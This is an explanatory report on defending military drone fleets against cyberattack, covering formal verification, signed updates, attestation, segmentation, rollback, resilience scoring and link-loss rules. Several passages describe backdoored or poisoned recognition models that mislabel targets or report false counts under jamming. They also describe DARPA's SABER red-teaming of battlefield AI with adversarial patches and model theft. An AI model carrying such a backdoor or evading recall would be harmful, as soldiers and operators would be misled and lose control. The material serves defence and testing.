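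The attackers had all the design documents, models, analysis results, source code and finished programs, but in six weeks they failed to get into the rebuilt helicopter. DARPA then gave them control of the software partition that ran the camera, and they could not get out of it or disrupt anything else. They failed again when the helicopter was in the air with two pilots on board. Cofer and colleagues describe two of the in-flight attacks. One came from an infected device in the USB socket used for data logging, and the other from tampered camera software that tried to change the helicopter's route.

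During the flight, a safety pilot could switch off the autonomous functions and fly the helicopter by hand. The risk was therefore smaller than DARPA suggests when it presents the flight as a test in which it was willing to risk the pilots' lives.

DARPA also writes that a proof of this kind implies nobody can hack the software. The attackers were more cautious in their final report, calling the aircraft resilient against "most forms of attack". They found no exploitable flaws in the rebuilt parts, but not every part had a proof. The helicopter's flight computer still used a commercial operating system, which the researchers accepted because the mission computer shielded it from outside contact. Most of the tool that assembled the final software was also unverified.

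### What the proofs do not cover

Cofer and colleagues assumed that an authorised operator may give any command, even one that crashes the aircraft. An attacker who steals an operator's identity can give the same commands, and the team saw "no straightforward mitigation" for this. A mathematically verified modem would still have run the KA-SAT attackers' program if its specification let the management system install programs. Proofs cannot prevent jamming either, so the team could only require that the aircraft switch to a planned behaviour when its link fails.

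*UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) describes an attack model that threatens drones relying only on the HACMS approach or only on runtime monitoring, in which software checks the drone's behaviour during flight. Separation controls which programs may exchange messages, but a harmful message can travel through a permitted connection.

A learned model has the same problem. The quadcopter's designers did not trust its camera software, which drew boxes round objects of a chosen colour, so they ran it in a separate compartment. A neural network could run there too, and the separation would stop a backdoored network from changing the drone's keys or route. The network could still label a tank as a lorry, because labels are its normal output. If the drone steers by the network's boxes, as the drones in *FlyTrap* did, a false box can also change its course, even though the network stays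 inside its compartment.

Researchers cannot prove the labels correct because nobody has a mathematical definition of what a tank looks like in every kind of light, mud and camouflage. They can prove narrower claims, for example that slightly brightening a particular picture will not change its label. But such a proof gives little assurance about a new picture of a different road.

Verification is also expensive. DARPA acknowledges that it takes expertise and that the tools are less polished than ordinary ones. Encouragingly, though, Boeing's own engineers did most of the work on the helicopter, with some help from the researchers. DARPA has since applied the tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks. An army could start with the code that reads incoming data, which DARPA links to roughly 80 per cent of publicly catalogued software flaws.

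### Signed updates, attestation and keys in hardware

Less demanding protections make it harder to install false software or copy a drone's identity. With signed updates, the developer signs each file with a private key, and the drone checks the signature before installing the file. A signature can be smaller than 100 bytes, and even a small processor can check it quickly. The main difficulty is guarding the private key, which should be on a machine that the update server cannot control. Otherwise, an intruder on the server could sign any file. The signature also has to cover the recognition model, but it shows only who approved the model, not whether the training data were clean.

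In attestation, a device sends cryptographic proof of which software it is running. To check a drone, a server sends it a random number. A protected part of the drone calculates a fingerprint of the installed software and signs it together with that number, so an attacker cannot replay an old answer. The server then compares the fingerprint with those of approved versions. This requires suitable hardware, time to read a large model file, and a radio transmission that could reveal the drone's position. It can also miss code that an attacker inserts into the drone's memory after the check.

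A chip can store a key and use it without ever releasing it. In the Newcastle experiment, the impersonator had a copy of a device's key. With such a chip, an enemy would have to connect using the captured drone itself, or break the chip open in a laboratory. The chip adds a part to every drone, and if each drone has its own key, somebody has to keep track of them all. Separate keys are still much safer than the single key in Unitree's robots.

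Software diversity means running different programs on different parts of a fleet. Suppose all 60 drones in a fleet run the same program, and there is a 10 per cent chance that it has a flaw an enemy can use. The army then has a 10 per cent chance of losing all 60. If half the drones run a second, independent program with the same chance of a flaw, the chance of losing all 60 falls to 1 per cent. But there is also an 18 per cent chance of losing exactly half, so the chance of losing any drones rises from 10 to 19 per cent. The expected loss is still six drones.

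Diversity is therefore worth the extra work if losing the whole fleet would be much more than twice as bad as losing half. The army has to test and update two programs instead of one. The army gains less if both programs use the same free software components or models trained on the same poisoned pictures.

### Attacking battlefield AI to test it

None of these protections shows how a recognition model will perform when an enemy tries to deceive it. DARPA's SABER programme (unrelated to the trust estimator of the same name) is meant to test this. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness* explains that researchers have mostly tested poisoning, adversarial patches and model theft in far more controlled conditions than a battlefield. It concludes that the operational risks "remain largely unknown".

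SABER is meant to create a permanent team that attacks military AI as an enemy would. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) names as targets an autonomous ground vehicle with colour cameras and lidar, and a drone with colour and thermal cameras. The team has to consider several sensors together, so fooling one camera may not be enough. The team will receive different amounts of information about the targets, which should show how much an attacker gains by capturing one or stealing its design.

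DARPA reports that the programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, is most concerned about combinations of attacks. For example, an intruder might copy a drone's model from a server and use it to design a pattern that the drone will misread.

DARPA asked for proposals for SABER on 12 March 2025 and closed the call on 6 May, according to the procurement tracker SamSearch (2025). No test results appear to be public, so SABER is so far better evidence of a gap in testing than of how well any particular system resists attack.

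### Limiting how far a breach spreads

Segmentation divides a network so that an intruder in one part cannot freely reach the others. The private mobile network in Poland lacked it, which let attackers move from a wind farm to a heat and power plant. Suppose a brigade has 60 drones, with six in each of ten units. If each unit has its own server and keys, a break-in at one server exposes only six drones. But the brigade has to maintain ten servers, and a unit that borrows a neighbour's drone has to give it new keys. If one central server can still update all 60 drones, an intruder on that server can reach them all despite the segmentation.

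The brigade can also limit how many drones one instruction can change. The number affected before anyone reacts is at most

*drones changed per hour × hours until someone notices*

Suppose an army has 1,000 drones and allows software changes on only 20 an hour. If staff notice after three hours that updated drones are failing, they have lost 60. Without the limit, the attacker could have disabled all 1,000 at once. But a hidden backdoor might go unnoticed for weeks, and even at 20 drones an hour it would reach the whole fleet in 50 hours. The army therefore also needs to test each new model thoroughly before releasing it.

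The drones could require a second signature from a separate machine that counts the changes. The update server should not enforce the limit alone, because an intruder who controlled it could switch the limit off. A command for all drones to return to base would have to be exempt, because a recall that took 50 hours would be useless. An intruder could misuse that exemption to ground the fleet, but the owner would at least get most of the drones back.

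When one device looks suspicious, operators can quarantine it, as the Army's NGC2 software did with an application. Cutting a drone off completely in mid-flight would remove any chance of calling it back, so it is usually better to keep the command link open but keep the drone's reports off the map and stop it from sending data to other drones. Once it returns, it should land away from the others in case it carries an infection that spreads by short-range radio. Trust scores, robust aggregation and checks between sensors are milder measures that reduce the influence of doubtful data without removing the device.

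### Zero trust and the breach of Cloud One

A zero trust network checks every user, device and request, regardless of its location. The Pentagon and its supporting contractors must reach a basic "target level" of zero trust by the end of fiscal 2027, in September 2027, and an advanced level by fiscal 2032, according to MeriTalk's *DISA Prepares New ICAM, Thunderdome Procurement Opportunities*.

Zero trust will take longer to reach weapons. *Pentagon names 2030 as target for cyber protection of weapons* (UA.News), a summary of a Defense News report, gives 2030 as the target for starting to introduce it in weapons and operational technology, the equipment that controls physical machinery. *Pentagon turns cybersecurity focus to weapons systems, operational technology* (Bernstein, 2026) describes a push to secure this equipment, much of which is old. Patrick Thompson of the US Coast Guard says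 certifying a gun system takes 15 years and some changes require opening a ship's hull.

Knowing what to do is not enough to keep control of networked devices. A new guide from the National Security Agency lists 84 activities for operational technology, including 26 high-impact steps that organisations can take now, according to ExecutiveGov's *Coast Guard Task Force Takes On Zero Trust at Scale*. The Coast Guard is behind schedule, and Thompson says that its staff know how to update a router but have no team to organise the work on 300 ships.

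The Pentagon also lacks an up-to-date view of its own equipment and accounts. In MeriTalk's *Pentagon Seeks to Modernize IT Beyond Network Consolidation*, Ryan McArthur, a senior Pentagon technology official, complained that he could not make decisions on "three-month-old Excel sheets". Outdated records would be a bigger problem for drones, because a unit can lose several in a day and needs to cancel their access quickly. A drone out of radio contact also can't check with a central server whether another drone is still trustworthy, so it has to rely on permissions it received earlier.

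A reported breach at the US Air Force shows that a zero trust design can still fail. Stone and Satter (2026) broke the story for Reuters on 27 November in *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform*. Cloud One hosts applications for logistics, personnel and aircraft maintenance, and some for command and control. Anonymous sources cited in TechRadar's *US Air Force cloud computing platform reportedly hacked in worrying cyberattack* said attackers used a software flaw to reach its control plane, the part administrators use to manage the platform. One source compared it to "a universal remote" that could show the status of aircraft or the movement of spare parts.

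The Pentagon has not confirmed the breach. McArthur declined to discuss it beyond saying that officials were working through the issues and that the reports came from leaked information. TechRadar reports that the breach was discovered during an upgrade in October 2026. It is unclear who the intruders were, how long they had access and whether they took or changed anything. None of the reports mentions an attack on AI. The response led the Air Force to pause planned repairs of other serious flaws and caused some administrators to lose access to their accounts.

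John Kindervag, who devised the zero trust model, argued in *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks* (Bernstein, 2026) that when a system calling itself zero trust fails, the cause is a policy failure somewhere in the process. He was not speaking specifically about Cloud One. His argument makes zero trust almost impossible to discredit, because any breach counts as evidence of poor implementation. It would be more useful to ask what intruders can do once they control the machines that enforce the checks. In a drone fleet, they might be able to approve their own requests, so limits on fleet-wide changes should not depend on those machines.

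### Losing ability in steps

Graceful degradation means losing ability step by step when parts fail. In *CAPD*, Chukkapalli, Joshi and colleagues (2022) built a small test system for a scouting platoon in which a camera sends video to a lieutenant's handheld device. Software measures the available bandwidth and chooses what the camera sends. The last column of the table, added here, shows what the lieutenant can still check.

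| Bandwidth | What the camera sends | What the lieutenant can check |
|---|---|---|
| High | Colour video | Colour, shape and movement |
| Medium | Greyscale video | Shape and movement |
| Low | Still pictures | Shape |
| Very low | The number of tanks, counted by a model on the device | Nothing in the picture |

If jamming blocks the normal mobile connection, the system switches to a slower long-range radio. If smoke or a cover blinds the camera, it uses a microphone to listen for armoured vehicles. If an attack disables the sensors at one location, it redirects nearby drones to look there. *CAPD* gives no measurements of how reliably the system makes these changes or how well they preserve the lieutenant's understanding of the battle.

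The last step in the table is useful when the alternative is silence, but an attacker can exploit it. An enemy who has planted a backdoor in the counting model can jam the link until the camera sends only its count. The lieutenant then receives "0 tanks" with no picture to reveal the error. The camera could reduce this risk by saving its pictures and sending them later, or by using gaps in the jamming to send a small still of anything that would change a decision. Chukkapalli and colleagues left the problem of poisoned sensor data to future work.

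### Restoring models, keys and manual control

The order of repairs matters. If operators send out new keys while the intruder still controls the management system, the intruder may receive them. Staff at the smaller Polish heat and power plant began restoring their controllers while the attackers still had access. They succeeded, but a more persistent attacker could have undone the work. A drone unit should therefore first rebuild or isolate its server, then replace the keys, and then restore the drones' software and models.

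Sending new keys by radio is safe only if the intruder cannot read the messages. If the drones encrypt everything with the stolen keys, technicians may have to connect to each one by cable. At five minutes per drone, one technician would need five hours for 60 drones. Drones with a private key locked in a chip could receive new keys by radio, provided the intruder had not altered the software that uses the chip. The unit also has to tell every remaining drone to reject the old keys, and a drone out of contact will keep accepting them until it reconnects.

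Rollback means returning to an earlier approved version of a program or model. Many devices block the installation of versions older than the current one, because an intruder could otherwise reinstall a properly signed version with a known flaw. The owner can still restore an old model by signing it again under a new version number, so that the device accepts it as an update.

Suppose a fleet has received ten weekly models, and investigators know only that someone poisoned the training after week six. Going back to week six is safer than going back to week nine, but the drones lose four weeks of learning, perhaps including how to recognise a new type of decoy. Operators also have to deal with the entries the bad model has already added to the map. Chukkapalli and colleagues planned software that would withdraw conclusions when the data behind them proved unreliable. This would help only if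 the map recorded which drone and model version had produced each entry.

Until the repairs are complete, people can do some of the work by hand. Pilots can steer the drones directly, and soldiers can watch the video without the model's labels, report by voice and mark a paper map. Two operators cannot closely watch video from six drones for hours, so their unit would have to cover less ground or accept missing more. Manual methods also fail if an intruder is still changing the video. Soldiers need to practise these methods in advance, as some did with their whiteboards at Fort Irwin.

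### A score that ignores false data

The US Army Research Laboratory has a measure that combines how much a force loses with how quickly it recovers:

*resilience = average performance over the mission ÷ normal performance*

Suppose a fleet loses 40 per cent of its drones one hour into a ten-hour mission and restores them evenly over the next four. On average, 20 per cent of the fleet is missing during those four hours, which is equivalent to losing the whole fleet for 0.8 hours. The score is therefore (10 − 0.8) ÷ 10 = 0.92. If the repairs take eight hours, the score falls to 0.84, and if the drones never return, it is 0.64. Fast repair therefore raises the score, as do strong defences.

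An average does not show when the loss happened. Losing every drone for 48 minutes also scores 0.92, even if the enemy attacked during those 48 minutes. The army could give more weight to the hours that matter most, if it can predict them.

The choice of performance measure can cause a worse error. If performance means the number of drones flying and reporting, a drone that sends false reports counts as healthy. Suppose 40 per cent of the drones send false reports from the start of the same mission. In one case, nobody notices. In the other, operators quarantine those drones after an hour and restore them evenly over the next four hours.

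| Response | Score if every reporting drone counts | Score if only honest drones count |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody notices | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Quarantine and repair | 0.92 | 0.88 |

The usual count includes drones that send false reports, so it gives a perfect score to a unit that never discovered the attack and a lower score to one that did. Counting only drones that report accurately ranks the second unit higher. Even this count understates the first unit's disadvantage, because it treats false reports as no worse than missing ones, when they can do more harm. Nobody knows during a battle which drones are reporting accurately, but the organisers of an exercise know where every vehicle is and can check the reports against those positions.

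### Autonomy and recall

The autonomy that helps drones survive jamming makes a breach harder to repair. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes drones in a June 2025 Ukrainian raid on Russian airfields that could adjust their course after losing the pilot's signal. Earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 could pursue a selected target after the link failed. The owner may be unable to recall such a drone, as with TAF's attack drone, and cannot replace a poisoned model while the drone is out of contact.

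The designer has to decide in advance what the drone does when its link fails. Each choice gives an enemy something different.

| Rule when the link fails | What the enemy gains by jamming | If the drone's model is corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Return to base | The mission ends | The owner gets the drone back for repair |
| Land at once | The enemy may capture it | The enemy may capture it, but it stops acting on the model |
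| Circle and wait | The drone uses up its battery | The owner can recall it if the link returns in time |
| Carry on | Little | Nobody can stop it |

Carrying on after losing the link makes most sense for a short flight against a target that a person has confirmed, because there is little time for anything to change. It makes less sense for a long search in which the drone chooses its own targets. A reconnaissance drone can usually return, since losing a few pictures is better than losing the aircraft. But it needs an accurate position fix to return, so an enemy who jams the link may also falsify the satellite navigation signals.

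A time limit offers a compromise. A drone that flies at 100 kilometres an hour and must break off ten minutes after its last authenticated message can travel at most about 17 kilometres in that time. A limit based on area is more precise, but it relies on the drone's position, which an enemy can falsify, while a timer can run on the drone's own clock. Designers could prevent a corrupted recognition model from extending the limit by putting the timer and the stop command in a small, separate, verified component, as the HACMS team separated the helicopter's controls from its camera.

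Shorter limits make jamming more useful, and armies under heavy jamming will want longer ones. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that a revision of US targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, says the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

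### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American policy on this is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to complete an attack within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. If they cannot, they must end the attack or get further instructions from an operator. The directive does not require a permanent link to every weapon, and a time limit on a drone out of contact would fit its rule well.

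The directive also requires protection against tampering and cyberattack, in proportion to the harm that could result if "unauthorized parties" interfered with the weapon. Operators need clear feedback on the weapon's status and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. The department's AI principles, which the directive incorporates, call for the ability to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. The armed services must design AI weapons to withstand adversarial attacks and spoofing, and monitor whether later changes require new tests.

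The 2012 version of the Department of Defense's directive referred to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". The current version refers to interference, which is broader because someone who spoofs a drone's position or fools its camera interferes with it without taking control. But the directive doesn't specify how much protection is enough or how long a weapon may operate without contact.

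The 2023 text may soon be out of date. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. On 24 July, Just Security described the update as still pending. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no new version appears to be public.

The existing directive excludes unarmed platforms, so it does not apply to a reconnaissance drone that puts a false tank on the map, even if a gun crew then fires at that position. CSIS argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should include the software that merges sensor data and selects targets. That would apply the directive's rules on testing and tampering to more of the chain between the drone and the gun, but the drone's own recognition model could still be exempt if the new definition covered only the software at headquarters.
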